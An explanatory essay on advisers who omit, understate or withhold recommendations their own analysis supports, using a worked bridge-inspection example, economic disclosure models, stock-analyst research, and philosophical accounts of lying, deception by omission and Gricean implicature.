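# Expert advice that omits recommendations the adviser's own analysis supports

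## What counts as leaving out a recommendation?

An omitted recommendation is a course of action that an adviser's own analysis supports but that the adviser does not state. The adviser may be a doctor, a structural engineer, an auditor, a committee of scientists, or a company reporting on the risks of an AI system it has built. The decision-maker, who may be a patient, a building's owner or a government minister, relies on the adviser's expert analysis to make a decision. An adviser can report every finding accurately and still steer that decision by omitting a recommendation or stating it too weakly.

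Many reports contain no recommendation and leave nothing out. A laboratory that returns a blood count has usually finished its job, because the count alone isn't enough to determine what the patient should do. Distinguishing such reports from those that do leave out a recommendation requires some account of what goes into a recommendation.

### Evidence, judgement and recommendation

The statistician Richard Royall divided scientific inference into three questions, which *A reckless guide to P-values* (2019) paraphrases as what the data show, what to believe now that one has them, and what to do. What to believe depends on the data and on what one thought before seeing them, and what to do depends on these and other considerations. An adviser can answer all three. For a damaged bridge, the adviser might present the width and growth rate of the cracks as evidence, judge that the main girder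 could fail, and recommend that the owner close the bridge.

Medical ethics draws a similar line between informing and recommending. *Paternalistic persuasion* (Fleisje, 2023) defines informing as telling a patient the risks and benefits of each option, as neutrally as possible, without giving an opinion. A doctor who recommends clearly states which option is best. One of Fleisje's examples comes from a video-recorded consultation in a Norwegian hospital. A pregnant patient had previously had surgery for myomas (benign growths in the womb), so contractions carried a raised risk of a life-threatening rupture. The doctor recommended a caesarean, stressed that this was advice, and said the staff would try to arrange a vaginal birth if the patient wanted one. Fleisje would count this as a recommendation even if the doctor had given no reasons for it.

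Context can turn a fact into a recommendation. *Prescribing unapproved medical devices?* describes a clinician who remarks that prolonged high blood glucose raises the risk of complications in pregnancy. The remark may well amount to advice for a pregnant patient who wants to know how to avoid complications, but it is only information in a general chat with someone who is not pregnant, because there the fact does not connect to a goal. A listener may also miss the connection because they lack other knowledge. In *Thinking Together*, Habgood-Coote (2024) imagines Ruth telling Mark that there are frogs on the cycle path. If Mark does not know that the species is endangered, he may not gather that he should take another route.

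### The four inputs

In addition to findings, a recommendation needs goals, a list of options, and a rule for choosing among the options when their outcomes are uncertain.

Medical guideline panels use a similar approach. Many of them use GRADE, a standard method for grading evidence and the recommendations based on it. According to *Methods for the Development of Healthcare Practice Recommendations Using Systematic Reviews*, a panel decides how strong a recommendation should be by considering the balance of good and bad consequences, the quality of the evidence, the values and preferences of the people affected, and the use of resources. The panel should also report whose values it assumed. These criteria match the four inputs only loosely, because the panel starts from a particular treatment and none of the criteria is a rule for choosing under uncertainty. But the method does show that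 a panel can't get from evidence to advice without relying on somebody's values.

### A bridge

Suppose an engineer inspects a road bridge, finds it unsafe, and estimates a 10% chance that it will collapse before its planned replacement. The engineer also estimates that a collapse would cost £200m, including deaths, so leaving the bridge open has an expected cost of £20m (10% of £200m). Closing it would cost £2m in diversions and lost trade. The owner wants to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. The engineer's findings therefore support closing the bridge, which is £18m cheaper.

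A *supported recommendation* is an action that follows from the adviser's own findings, given the decision-maker's goals and the options available. It need not be the right action. If the engineer has overestimated the danger, the engineer's analysis still supports closure.

The support disappears quite easily when the other inputs change:

- **Goals.** The bridge carries the only road to a hospital, and the owner ranks keeping that road open above any saving. The cracks are as wide as before, but they no longer support closure.
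- **Options.** A contractor offers temporary steel props for £0.5m, which would cut the chance of collapse to 0.25%. The expected cost of a collapse falls to £0.5m and the total to £1m. The findings now support the props.
- **Rule.** Closing the bridge costs £25m instead of £2m. An owner who wants the lowest expected cost should leave it open, because £20m is less than £25m. An owner who wants the least bad worst outcome should close it, because £25m is less than £200m.

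The relevant goals are the decision-maker's. Habgood-Coote ties advice to what the person advised wants, aims for, or has already accepted as a rule. An adviser may try to change those aims, but a financial adviser who urged a client to care more about family would be overstepping. An engineer who does not know what the owner wants can still give a conditional recommendation, such as "If you want the lowest expected cost, close the bridge."

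### Five cases

To compare what the engineer might write, it helps to add two half-measures to the original example.

| Option | Cost of the measure | Expected cost of collapse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave open | £0 | £20m | £20m |
| Monitor the cracks | £0.1m | £19m | £19.1m |
| Impose a weight limit | £1m | £6m | £7m |
| Close | £2m | £0 | £2m |

**Silence.** The engineer describes the cracks and gives the 10% estimate and both cost figures, but makes no recommendation. The report still contains the evidence and judgement the owner needs to work out the answer. Leaving out the £2m as well would be a different and larger omission, because the owner could no longer do that.

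An **understated** recommendation is weaker than the one the analysis supports. The engineer recommends monitoring the cracks, which removes less than a twentieth of the expected cost. A recommendation can also name the right action too weakly, as in "The owner may wish to consider closure". Guideline writers treat such wording as part of the content. The *UK clinical guideline for the prevention and treatment of osteoporosis* separates strong recommendations from conditional ones. It cites advice from NICE, the body that writes guidance for England's health service, to use a verb such as "offer" for strong recommendations.

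Uncertainty about a finding weakens a recommendation only when it is large enough to change which option is better. An engineer might defend the soft wording by saying that the 10% is a rough guess. This defence has some support in the literature on GRADE, which grades the quality of evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation. *The GRADE System for Rating Clinical Guidelines* objects to this separation because a strong recommendation based on poor evidence seems implausible, except perhaps a warning against something like a potent toxin. The bridge is a similar exception. Closing it is cheaper at any chance of collapse above 1%, since 1% of £200m is £2m, so the advice would stand even if the engineer's estimate were several times too high.

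The engineer leaves closure off the list of options and correctly recommends a weight limit as the best of the remaining three, ahead of leaving the bridge open or monitoring it. Which recommendation the findings support depends on the options available, so an adviser who shortens the list changes what seems to follow from the findings without changing any numbers. Leaving out closure is correct if the owner has no legal power to close the road, but not if the owner merely dislikes the idea.

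**Second-best offered as best.** A second-best recommendation is for an option the adviser thinks is achievable but worse than another. The engineer thinks the bridge should be closed but expects the owner to refuse, so recommends a weight limit and calls it the right response to the inspection. The engineer would have left nothing out by writing "close the bridge, and if you will not, impose a weight limit". The cases can overlap, since a weight limit is also weaker than closure, and the engineer may have dropped closure from the list of options to make the weight limit look best.

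In a **declared abstention**, the engineer sets out the findings and costs and adds, "I make no recommendation about closure." As with silence, the engineer leaves out the recommendation, but here the owner knows it is missing and can ask for one or pay someone else to make one.

Real advisers sometimes decline to make a recommendation and then make one anyway. *What would you recommend doctor?* reproduces a consultation about breast surgery in which the patient asks what the surgeon would recommend. The surgeon replies, "I can just give you information", but then suggests, with many hesitations, that removing only part of the breast would be suitable. Later the surgeon repeats that view and adds that the patient will decide. The recommendation is so hedged that the patient could fairly wonder whether there had been one. Denying that something is advice does not settle whether it is. Archard,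 in *Philosophical Advice* (2021), argues that philosophers who publish practical ethical recommendations are giving advice, and criticises the plea that they did not mean it as advice.

### When the adviser has no conclusion

Now suppose the engineer can say only that the chance of collapse is between 0.1% and 20%. The expected cost of leaving the bridge open is then between £0.2m and £40m, a range that includes the £2m cost of closing it. If the engineer has no reason to favour either end of the range, the analysis doesn't support a recommendation about closure, so none has been left out. But the findings may well support a further test, and if they do, an engineer who doesn't mention it has left out a recommendation.

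A different engineer knows what the owner wants and has both figures but has never compared them. By the definition above, this is an omitted recommendation, because closure follows from the findings whether or not anyone has drawn the inference. The engineer did not withhold it, though, and any fault is in the quality of the work. From the report alone, an outsider may find it hard to tell these engineers from one who reached a firm view and kept it back, and would need the working notes or a frank answer to be sure.

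### What kind of act advising is

The philosopher John Searle set out conditions for advising in *Speech Acts* (1969), which van Poppel's *Anticipating resistance to health advice* (2019) quotes in full. The speaker must refer to a future act of the hearer, and must both believe and have a reason to believe that the act will benefit the hearer. It must not be obvious to both of them that the hearer will do it anyway, and the utterance must count as an undertaking that the act is in the hearer's best interest.

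Under Searle's conditions, the silent engineer has not advised closure at all, because the engineer mentioned no future act of the owner's. The second-best recommendation is harder to classify. The engineer believes that a weight limit will benefit the owner, since it cuts the expected cost from £20m to £7m, so Searle's sincerity condition holds. But advising the limit also commits the engineer to its being in the owner's *best* interest, which the engineer does not believe. Van Poppel would close this gap by rewriting the sincerity condition to require that belief.

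Van Poppel also requires that the adviser want the hearer to do the act, which seems too strong. Habgood-Coote observes that one can sensibly say "I advise you to go to Dotori, but I don't want you to go", whereas it is very odd to advise someone to go while denying that they ought to. An engineer who lives across the river can recommend closure even if she hates the idea.

Philosophers disagree about whether a report of findings is advice. Searle later accepted that one can advise someone *that* something is so or advise someone *to* do something, and Habgood-Coote thinks a friend can advise just by asking good questions. Kim (2025), in *How to Guide with Words*, contrasts Joseph Raz, who holds that an adviser mainly intends to convey information, with Eric Wiland, who holds that an adviser must intend to direct the hearer towards an action. Kim sides with Wiland. The disagreement matters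 less for omitted recommendations than one might expect, because Raz's own example of the information in a piece of advice is that a certain Oxford college is "your best choice", and the silent engineer has given no such verdict.

Hinchman's *Advising as Inviting to Trust* (2005) distinguishes two things an adviser can do. She can merely pass on useful information, in which case the hearer acts on a reason he already had. Or, out of care for his interests, she can invite him to trust her about what he should do, and his trust gives him a reason he would otherwise lack. Hinchman thinks such trust is reasonable by default if there is some sign that the adviser is not purely self-interested, though evidence of incompetence or bad motives can defeat it. An owner who cannot check a structural calculation can therefore act on "close the bridge" because the engineer said it. An engineer who reports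 the measurements but makes no recommendation invites the owner to trust the measurements and leaves him to work out alone what to do about them.

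## How does an omitted recommendation change a decision?

When a bridge inspection report contains no recommendation, the bridge's owner has to work out why. The engineer may have found nothing wrong, or may have found danger and not said what to do about it. If the owner can't tell which, the report can leave them worse off than if nobody had inspected the bridge.

### Silence read as "no action needed"

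Suppose the owner can't interpret crack measurements and reads the report only for an instruction. Suppose also that 30% of bridges like this one are unsafe, which, as before, means a 10% chance of a £200m collapse. The other 70% carry no risk, and closing any bridge costs £2m. Engineers who find a bridge sound recommend nothing, and so do half of those who find one unsafe.

With no engineer, the owner would put the expected cost of leaving the bridge open at £6m (30% of £20m) and would close it.

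Now an engineer inspects the bridge and recommends nothing. An owner who trusts this silence puts the chance of danger at zero and leaves the bridge open. A sceptical owner allows for the engineers who keep quiet. Silent reports cover all of the sound bridges, which are 70% of the total, and half of the unsafe ones, which are another 15%. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives:

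P(unsafe | silence) = 0.15 / (0.70 + 0.15) = 0.15 / 0.85 ≈ 18%

The expected cost of leaving the bridge open is 18% of £20m, or £3.6m. That is still more than £2m, so the sceptical owner closes it.

Over 100 such bridges, the totals come out as follows.

| Situation | Bridges closed | Cost of closures | Expected cost of collapses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No engineer | 100 | £200m | £0 | £200m |
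| Every engineer who finds danger recommends closure | 30 | £60m | £0 | £60m |
| Half stay silent, owners trust silence | 15 | £30m | £300m | £330m |
| Half stay silent, owners are sceptical | 100 | £200m | £0 | £200m |

Trusting owners pay £130m more than owners who never hired an engineer. Sceptical owners avoid that loss but get nothing for the inspection fee, because they close all 100 bridges, including the 70 that are sound. Sceptical owners would have saved £140m if every engineer who found danger had recommended closure.

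If some engineers leave out repairs they know a bridge needs, readers can no longer rely on a report without recommendations to mean that a bridge is sound. An engineer who has found a bridge sound can avoid this problem by writing "No action needed", because an engineer who had found a bridge unsafe could not write that without lying.

An owner can sometimes reasonably take a missing recommendation as a sign that a bridge is safe. If fewer than about 26% of the engineers who find danger keep quiet, a bridge whose report makes no recommendation has less than a 10% chance of being unsafe. Leaving it open then costs less than £2m on average, and the owner is right to do so, even though a bridge will occasionally collapse. But an owner with one bridge and one report has little way of knowing how often engineers keep quiet.

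### Having the evidence without the conclusion

An owner who reads and understands the findings is in a better position. If the report contains everything the engineer knows, an ideal reasoner with the same goals loses nothing when the recommendation is missing.

Real owners may get stuck before they can compare the costs. A report might give the width of the cracks and how fast they are growing, but leave the owner to estimate the chance of collapse. The engineer can estimate it partly because they have seen many other cracked girders. If none of that experience is written down, even an ideal reasoner can't reconstruct the estimate. "The owner had all the data" is therefore a good defence only if the engineer wrote down the judgement as well as the measurements, and the owner could do the rest.

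Davies (2022), in *Why do experts give simple advice?*, models an advisee who can't supply what the expert leaves out. The expert tells her whether to take an action, such as a medical treatment, that has a 50% chance of being the right one. He can also name a condition under which to take it, such as a particular symptom. She can check a condition once he has named it, but until then she doesn't know which conditions matter. If he names none, she follows the bare advice and is right half the time, whereas the best possible condition from a competent expert would make her right every time. Davies's expert still recommends an action when he leaves out the condition, but the advisee, like the owner with the crack measurements, can't work out the missing piece by thinking harder.

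A bridge owner who can't tell from the findings what to do may pay a second engineer to work it out, which adds a fee and some weeks of delay. Or the owner may carry on as before, so a bridge that is already open stays open. Omitting the recommendation therefore tends to favour whatever is happening now.

### Weak advice and unlisted options

A weak recommendation gives the owner a starting point. If the engineer proposes a weight limit, the discussion will probably be about whether the limit should be 7.5 or 10 tonnes, and closure may never come up. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to the first figure they hear.

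Weak advice can also mislead an owner who reasons correctly. The £1m weight limit cuts the expected cost of a collapse by 70%. If it did so however likely a collapse was, it would be the cheapest of the four options only when the chance of collapse was between about 0.7% and 1.7%. Below that range, leaving the bridge alone would be cheaper, and above it, closing the road would be. So an owner who takes the weight limit as the engineer's honest best advice, and knows nothing else about the danger, should conclude that the chance of collapse is at most about 1.7%. The engineer's own estimate is six times as high. The owner may then use the lower figure in other decisions, such as whether to let a school's light minibus cross.

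If the report also includes the 10% estimate, a careful owner will notice that it doesn't fit the advice. But they may decide the engineer has an unstated reason for thinking a weight limit is enough.

An option that the engineer never lists is even harder for the owner to discover. If the temporary steel props are available, an owner who has never heard of them will close the bridge and pay £1m more than necessary. The closed bridge harms nobody, so nothing happens to make the owner suspect the loss.

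Scepticism helps much less here. The sceptical owner could correct for silence about closure because they knew that the engineer might have recommended it, but they can't estimate how likely the engineer is to have withheld an option they have never thought of. Davies points out that the expert also escapes blame. When advice turns out badly, an advisee who doesn't know the possible causes can't complain that the expert should have mentioned one of them. She can only ask a general question, such as what else the expert considered and why he rejected it.

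### Why silence should not work, and why it does

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument that withholding information should be pointless. In a simple example, a seller's product has a quality from 1 to 5, with each number equally likely. The seller knows the number and can prove it or say nothing, but can't lie. The buyer will pay more for a higher number.

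If every seller stayed silent, the buyer would assume the average, which is 3. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 would do better by proving it, so they speak up. The buyer then knows that a silent seller has a 1, 2 or 3, and assumes the new average of 2, so sellers with a 3 speak up too. The buyer now assumes 1.5, the average of 1 and 2, so sellers with a 2 also speak. Only sellers with a 1 have nothing to gain by speaking, and the buyer correctly concludes that a silent seller has a 1. Economists call this process unravelling.

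The argument depends on the buyer being sure that the seller has evidence. Dye in 1985, and Jung and Kwon in 1988, worked out what happens when the seller might have none. Suppose half of sellers have no evidence about quality, and their products average 3. A buyer can't tell whether a silent seller has no evidence or is hiding a bad result, and so expects an average quality of about 2.6. The unravelling stops partway because sellers who know they have a 1 or a 2 do better by staying silent, while those with a 3 or more still disclose.

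An engineer who concluded that the bridge should close but didn't say so can likewise be mistaken for one of the colleagues who never compared the costs.

Onuchic (2022), in *Advisors with Hidden Motives*, describes another way unravelling can fail. In her model, the buyer doesn't know how much the seller gains from a sale, and the seller may lose from it. If the seller says nothing, the buyer can't tell whether the seller has bad news about a product they want to sell or good news about one they would rather not sell.

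Even where the argument for unravelling holds, it depends on the buyer thinking it through. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple game in which a sender could choose whether to disclose private information to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much each sender withheld was closely related to what that sender expected receivers to do, and these expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information, at least when they didn't get repeated feedback, so withholding was a sensible strategy.

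The dependence on feedback is a problem for people who rely on advice about rare disasters. In the bridge example, only about 1.8% of bridges with a silent report collapse (18% of them are unsafe, and 10% of those fall). An owner who trusts 20 silent reports on separate bridges has roughly a 70% chance of never seeing a collapse, and may well conclude that trusting silence works. But an owner has more reason to trust silence than a receiver in a laboratory game does, because an engineer has a duty to the owner that a sender doesn't have to a receiver.

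### Reputation

Davies offers an explanation of why an expert who wants the advisee to choose well would still leave out something useful. Neither of them knows whether the expert is competent, and a condition he names will help predict whether the action is right only if he is. If he just advises taking the action, the advisee learns nothing about his competence from the result, because any expert would be right half the time. If he also names a condition, the advisee can judge him by whether it predicted correctly.

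In one of Davies's worked cases, the advisee initially thinks there is a 25% chance that the expert is competent. Naming the condition raises her chance of acting correctly from 50% to 60%. If she does act correctly, her estimate of his competence rises to 37.5%. If she doesn't, it falls to about 6%. Weighted by their probabilities, these estimates average 25%, so naming the condition is a gamble that leaves the expert's expected reputation unchanged.

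Whether the expert takes the gamble depends on how he values his reputation. If a fall in reputation would hurt him more than an equal rise would help, he would rather avoid it. Davies models this by setting the expert's payoff from reputation at *w* times the square root of the advisee's belief in his competence, where *w* is the weight he puts on reputation. A correct decision by the advisee is worth 1 to the expert. In the case above, the expert names the condition only if *w* is below about 3.07. Davies argues that larger weights are plausible because a reputation brings future work. For an expert who will advise in ten more rounds and discounts each successive round by a further 5%, the future benefits of accurate advice are worth about 7.6 times those of the present round.

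A similar motive could lead an engineer to avoid advice specific enough to be proved wrong, and to write "Keep the bridge under review" instead of "Close the bridge if the cracks widen by 2mm before March". Davies's model doesn't cover this case, because its expert always recommends an action. The engineer's incentives are also more lopsided. If the owner closes the bridge, nobody will find out whether it would have collapsed, and the owner sees only a £2m bill. If the engineer keeps quiet about an unsafe bridge, it will still be standing nine times out of ten. But a collapse after the engineer kept quiet could end their career, and fear of that might lead some engineers to recommend closure too readily.

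Davies also considers what the advisee can do about it. Suppose the expert keeps a wage only if her belief in his competence stays above some threshold. She can remove the gamble by setting the threshold so low that he is certain to keep the wage, or so high that he is certain to lose it. In practice, she would hire an adviser with a secure post, or one whose contract ends with the report. But an adviser whose job doesn't depend on the report may stop checking the work. The model doesn't address this, because Davies's expert can't improve the condition by working harder.

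Davies is not satisfied by the more flattering explanation of simple advice, that experts leave things out to spare their readers effort, because it could justify leaving out any amount of detail if one assumes that readers find detail tiring enough. It explains a missing recommendation even less well. "Close the bridge" is the easiest sentence in the report to read, so an engineer who wanted to spare the owner effort would cut the crack measurements first.

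### Hidden interests and pay

In Onuchic's main model, a seller decides in advance which news to pass on. The seller's best policy is to reveal good news and conceal bad news about the more profitable products, and to do the opposite for the less profitable ones. A broker who earns a large commission on one fund and a small one on another would conceal the first fund's poor results and the second fund's good ones. The client might never seriously consider the second fund, much as the bridge owner never considers steel props.

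Regulators often respond by making advisers reveal their interests. Onuchic shows that this can leave buyers with less information. A seller who wants to steer buyers from one product to another has to tell them something about the products. Once buyers can see which sales are profitable, steering stops working, and the seller loses that reason to inform them. Transparency makes the seller less informative if each further improvement in the buyer's opinion adds less to the chance of a sale than the one before, and more informative if each adds more.

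The result changes when the seller can't commit to a policy beforehand and chooses what to disclose after seeing the news. Revealing the seller's interests then always makes the seller more forthcoming, although they may put less effort into finding things out. This version strengthens the case for revealing interests, and it seems closer to ordinary advice because few advisers commit to a published disclosure rule.

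Commissions can distort a recommendation even when the customer knows about them. In *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, Chung and Harbaugh study an expert who knows which of two products is good. The customer can buy either or walk away, and the expert earns nothing if they walk away. Suppose one product pays 50% more commission, the two would be equally valuable if good, and the expert doesn't mind lying. In equilibrium, the expert recommends the better-paid product whenever it is the good one and half the time when it isn't, so a recommendation for it is right two times in three. Customers who understand this walk away more often when they hear that recommendation, and the lost sales exactly cancel the higher commission, which keeps the expert from recommending the better-paid product every time.

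When Chung and Harbaugh ran the game with volunteers, the experts favoured the better-paid option, and the decision-makers discounted recommendations for it slightly more than they needed to. When the decision-makers weren't sure whether the expert was biased, biased experts lied more, and experts with equal commissions tended to recommend the option that a biased expert would not, because it looked less suspicious. Decision-makers didn't seem to discount this advice enough.

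Other evidence is less favourable to disclosure. In a 2005 experiment that Chung and Harbaugh discuss, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found that people did not fully discount advice from experts with known biases. Experts also lied less when their bias was undisclosed, since disclosure can make an expert feel entitled to exaggerate. The two experiments used different games, so each result may hold in its own setting.

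Equal commissions don't guarantee honest advice either. If the decision-maker already leans towards one option, an expert gains by recommending it even when the other is better, because that recommendation is more likely to lead to a sale. Chung and Harbaugh call this pandering, and their volunteers did it. An engineer who knows the owner hates the idea of closing the road is under similar pressure to recommend a weight limit. The game also doesn't let the expert recommend choosing neither option. A real salesperson could, but would earn nothing for it.

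### What stock analysts leave out

Brokerage firms employ analysts to rate shares, usually on a scale from "strong buy" to "strong sell". Their advice is useful to study because researchers can check afterwards how the shares performed and how investors traded.

*Are Investors Naive About Incentives?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2004) sets out several reasons for analysts to avoid saying "sell". Any investor can act on "buy", but "sell" mostly matters to people who already own the shares, so it brings the brokerage less trading. Company managers complain about low ratings and may stop talking to an analyst who gives them. The pressure is greater on affiliated analysts, whose firm belongs to an investment bank that handles the company's share issues and wants more of that business. In the paper's data, only 4.5% of recommendations were negative.

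An analyst can stop writing about a company instead of writing "sell". Maureen McNichols and Patricia O'Brien studied 523 analysts at 129 brokerage firms, who together covered 3,774 companies. *The Trouble with Good News* (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 1997) reports their finding that analysts started covering companies when their information was favourable and stopped when it was unfavourable. An analyst's last recommendation before dropping a company therefore rarely reflected the bad news. The dropped companies had a lower return on equity (profit relative to the shareholders' investment) than those analysts had just started covering. When analysts did publish bad news, they were slower to do so, with a median gap of 127 days between downgrades, against 98 for upgrades.

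Some of these omissions may be innocent. Analysts choose most of the companies they cover and prefer those they think well of. Malmendier and Shanthikumar note that this would make the recommendations too optimistic even if every one were sincere. An analyst who loses interest in a company isn't necessarily hiding an opinion of it. But McNichols suspected that some analysts telephoned fund managers with bad news before it became public. If she was right, those analysts withheld the recommendation only from investors who couldn't expect a call.

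Later research supports the idea that silent analysts often know something bad. Scherbina (2008), in *Suppressed Negative Information and Future Underperformance*, measured withheld news by the proportion of analysts who had stopped revising their annual earnings forecasts for a company. A higher proportion predicted disappointing earnings and a fall in the share price around the announcement. The market was therefore slow to react to the analysts' silence, although institutions tended to sell as the proportion rose.

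Chinese analysts almost never recommend selling. Shi and Yang (2024), in *The Truth of Silence*, found that 0.13% of 866,871 analyst reports from 2010 to 2023 had a "sell" or "strong sell" rating, while 90% had a "buy" or "strong buy" rating. For each company, they took the brokerages that had covered it in the past year and averaged the time since each one's last report. The tenth of shares with the longest average silence returned 0.99 percentage points a month less than the tenth with the shortest. Companies with long silences also later had more bad news, less good news and worse earnings surprises.

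Busy analysts might produce the same pattern, if shares drift down when nobody is promoting them. Shi and Yang try to separate the explanations using a Chinese rule that makes analysts' visits to companies public, since an analyst who visits a company and then publishes nothing has evidently not forgotten about it. The gap in returns was 1.08 points a month among companies that analysts visited during the silence, and 0.95 among the rest. Silence therefore predicted poor returns even where analysts were paying attention, but the two gaps are close, and it's unclear from the visits alone how much of the silence was deliberate.

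Losses from understated recommendations depend on who reads them. Malmendier and Shanthikumar compared trades on the New York Stock Exchange from 1993 to 2002, using trade size to distinguish individual investors from institutions. After a "hold" recommendation, large traders sold, while small traders did nothing unusual. After a "buy", large traders did nothing unusual, while small traders bought. Large traders seem to have read each recommendation as one step less favourable, much as the sceptical bridge owner adjusts for silence. Small traders took the recommendations literally, and a portfolio built that way lost money.

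Large traders also bought on a "strong buy" only when it came from an unaffiliated analyst, while small traders responded equally to both kinds. One defence of the small traders is that looking up an analyst's affiliation takes effort. Malmendier and Shanthikumar reply that an investor who couldn't tell the analysts apart should still have discounted every recommendation for the average bias, and so should have sold on "hold". They also doubt that small investors were merely inattentive, because people who follow recommendations closely ought to notice how few are "sell". This last point is weaker, because someone who reads one recommendation about one company doesn't see the overall distribution. The owner of one bridge likewise doesn't see how often engineers leave out recommendations.

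The evidence so far doesn't show whether the analysts believed what they wrote. To investigate this, Malmendier and Shanthikumar compared analysts' recommendations with their earnings forecasts in a 2014 paper. An analyst who is sincerely too optimistic about a company should be too optimistic in both. The researchers found analysts whose recommendations were more optimistic than their own forecasts, a pattern they called speaking in two tongues. In effect, such an analyst reports findings that support one recommendation but publishes a more favourable one, and a reader who can interpret the forecast may notice the difference.

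If investors don't discount biased advice, an independent brokerage wins few customers from its rivals by being more accurate. In their 2004 paper, Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that analysts whose firms never handled share issues had the least upward bias, but that small investors showed no unusual reaction to their recommendations. They also found that affiliated analysts inflated their ratings more for companies that more analysts covered.

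## Is leaving out a recommendation deceptive?

An engineer who finds a bridge unsafe but recommends nothing can leave the owner believing it is sound. The owner may well feel deceived. The engineer may reply that everything in the report was true and that the owner drew the wrong conclusion without help. Deciding who is right requires distinguishing several things that people confuse when they talk about dishonesty.

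### Lying, deceiving, misleading and withholding

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition of lying is making a statement you believe to be false to someone else, with the intention that they believe it. An engineer who thinks a bridge is unsafe but writes "The bridge is sound" to reassure the owner has lied, even if the owner doesn't believe it. Because this definition requires a statement, it rules out lies of omission, so an engineer who writes nothing about the bridge's safety has not lied about it.

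Silence can be a statement if people have agreed beforehand what it will mean. In the California case *People v. Meza* (1987), a prospective juror stayed silent and did not raise his hand in response to questions. The courts took this as a negative answer and found him guilty of perjury. Similarly, an owner and an engineer could agree that a blank recommendations page means "no action needed". If the engineer then found a danger and left the page blank, the engineer would be lying.

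Some writers define lying more broadly. The psychologist Paul Ekman includes withholding information with the intent to deceive, and the linguist Jörg Meibauer includes true statements that convey something the speaker believes is false. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Ekman's definition makes lying the same as intentional deception, which leaves no separate word for saying what one believes is false.

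Deceiving someone traditionally means intentionally causing them to hold a false belief. This doesn't require a statement. In Immanuel Kant's example, a man packs a bag as though he were going on holiday, in order to catch a thief. But deception has to succeed. An owner who trusts the report and leaves an unsafe bridge open because the report recommended nothing may have been deceived. If the owner is sceptical and closes the bridge anyway, there was at most an attempt to deceive them. Many philosophers use "mislead" for causing a false belief, whether intentionally or not.

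Withholding information need not produce a false belief. Mahon's *Secrets vs. Lies* distinguishes reticence from keeping a secret by whether the speaker thinks the information is relevant to the exchange. A passenger who doesn't tell a stranger on a plane about an inoperable tumour is merely reticent, but may be keeping a secret by not telling their own son. An engineer who thinks the road should close but leaves this out of the inspection report is keeping a secret in Mahon's sense, whereas one who never compared the two costs has not formed a view to withhold.

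Mahon doesn't regard secrets as deceptive, but he argues that they need a justification, because someone who keeps a secret would want to be told it if the positions were reversed. Without a justification, they treat the other person as less deserving of information merely for being someone else. Many secrets do have a justification, as with surprise parties, secret ballots and anonymous peer review. An engineer who leaves out a recommendation to avoid an awkward conversation with the owner has no such justification.

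Mahon also quotes the philosopher Thomas Carson, who holds that withholding information can amount to deception where there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional obligation to provide it. Most people who give advice for a living are in that position. But an unmet expectation isn't enough by itself to make withholding deceptive. If the engineer takes the fee and never sends a report, the owner knows the engineer has failed to deliver and doesn't form a false belief about the bridge as a result.

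### Causing a false belief and letting one persist

The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan gave the best-known account of deception by omission in a 1977 paper, *The Intent to Deceive*. They distinguished four effects a deceiver can have on someone's beliefs, and said that a deceiver can either cause or allow each one. The examples here apply their scheme to the bridge.

| Effect on the owner | The engineer causes it | The engineer allows it |
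|---|---|---|
| Gains a false belief | Writes that a cracked girder is sound | Watches the owner misread a diagram and doesn't correct them |
| Keeps a false belief | Talks the owner out of a doubt that was about to change their mind | Hears the owner call the bridge safe and says nothing |
| Loses a true belief | Distracts the owner so that they forget a warning | Notices that the owner has forgotten a warning and doesn't remind them |
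| Never gains a true belief | Removes the page about the cracks | Doesn't mention the cracks |

Chisholm and Feehan called the first two rows positive deception and the last two negative deception. They thought the bottom right-hand cell, where someone merely fails to add to another person's true beliefs, was the least bad. Others deny that this is deception at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the objection by distinguishing not knowing what the capital of Estonia is from thinking that it is Riga. Chisholm and Feehan themselves noted that Augustine and Thomas Aquinas did not call it deception to withhold the truth.

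An engineer who leaves out a recommendation to close a bridge comes much closer to causing a trusting owner's false belief than to allowing it. The owner would have closed the bridge if nobody had inspected it, and he gains the false belief from a document that the engineer wrote and handed over. The omission therefore does not fit well in the mildest cell, though it may seem to because the owner never learns that the engineer favours closure.

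Suppose the owner already thought the bridge was safe and ordered the inspection only because the insurer insisted. Chisholm and Feehan say that a deceiver causes a false belief to continue when the person would have given it up if the deceiver had not acted. This owner would have kept thinking the bridge was safe without any report, so the engineer has only let the belief continue.

This result depends on comparing the report that omits the recommendation with no report at all. Compared with a complete report, the engineer made the difference in both cases, since a recommendation to close would have changed either owner's mind. The comparison with no report seems fairer, because otherwise every failure to correct someone would count as causing their mistake. Even under that comparison, an engineer whose owner was confident from the start could still have made the difference, if the owner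 would otherwise have hired someone who would have recommended closing.

### How readers draw conclusions from silence

The engineer's defence was that the owner drew the wrong conclusion unaided. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) explains why this is only partly true. Grice observed that people in a conversation normally assume that everyone is trying to serve its purpose, and interpret one another accordingly. For example, they expect each other to be as informative as the purpose requires, a rule Grice called the first maxim of quantity. He called what a speaker conveys through such assumptions, beyond the words themselves, an "implicature".

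Grice's best-known example is a reference for a pupil who has applied for a job in philosophy. The teacher writes only that the candidate's command of English is excellent and that his attendance at tutorials has been regular. The reader can reason that the teacher isn't refusing to help, because he bothered to write, and that he must know more, because he taught the pupil. The teacher also knows that the reader wants more. So he must want to convey something he is unwilling to put on paper, namely that the candidate is no good at philosophy.

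A bridge owner can reason in much the same way: "The engineer knows I asked what the bridge needs and is competent to answer. If the bridge needed closing, the engineer would have told me. The report makes no recommendations, so the bridge doesn't need anything."

Both readers assume that the writer would have included anything important, but only the teacher's reader arrives at the truth. For Grice, the difference depends on how visibly the writer breaks the maxim. The teacher breaks it blatantly, which Grice calls flouting, so the reader notices and looks for a reason. The engineer breaks it quietly, so the owner goes on assuming that the report contains everything it should. Grice says that someone who does this will in some cases be liable to mislead.

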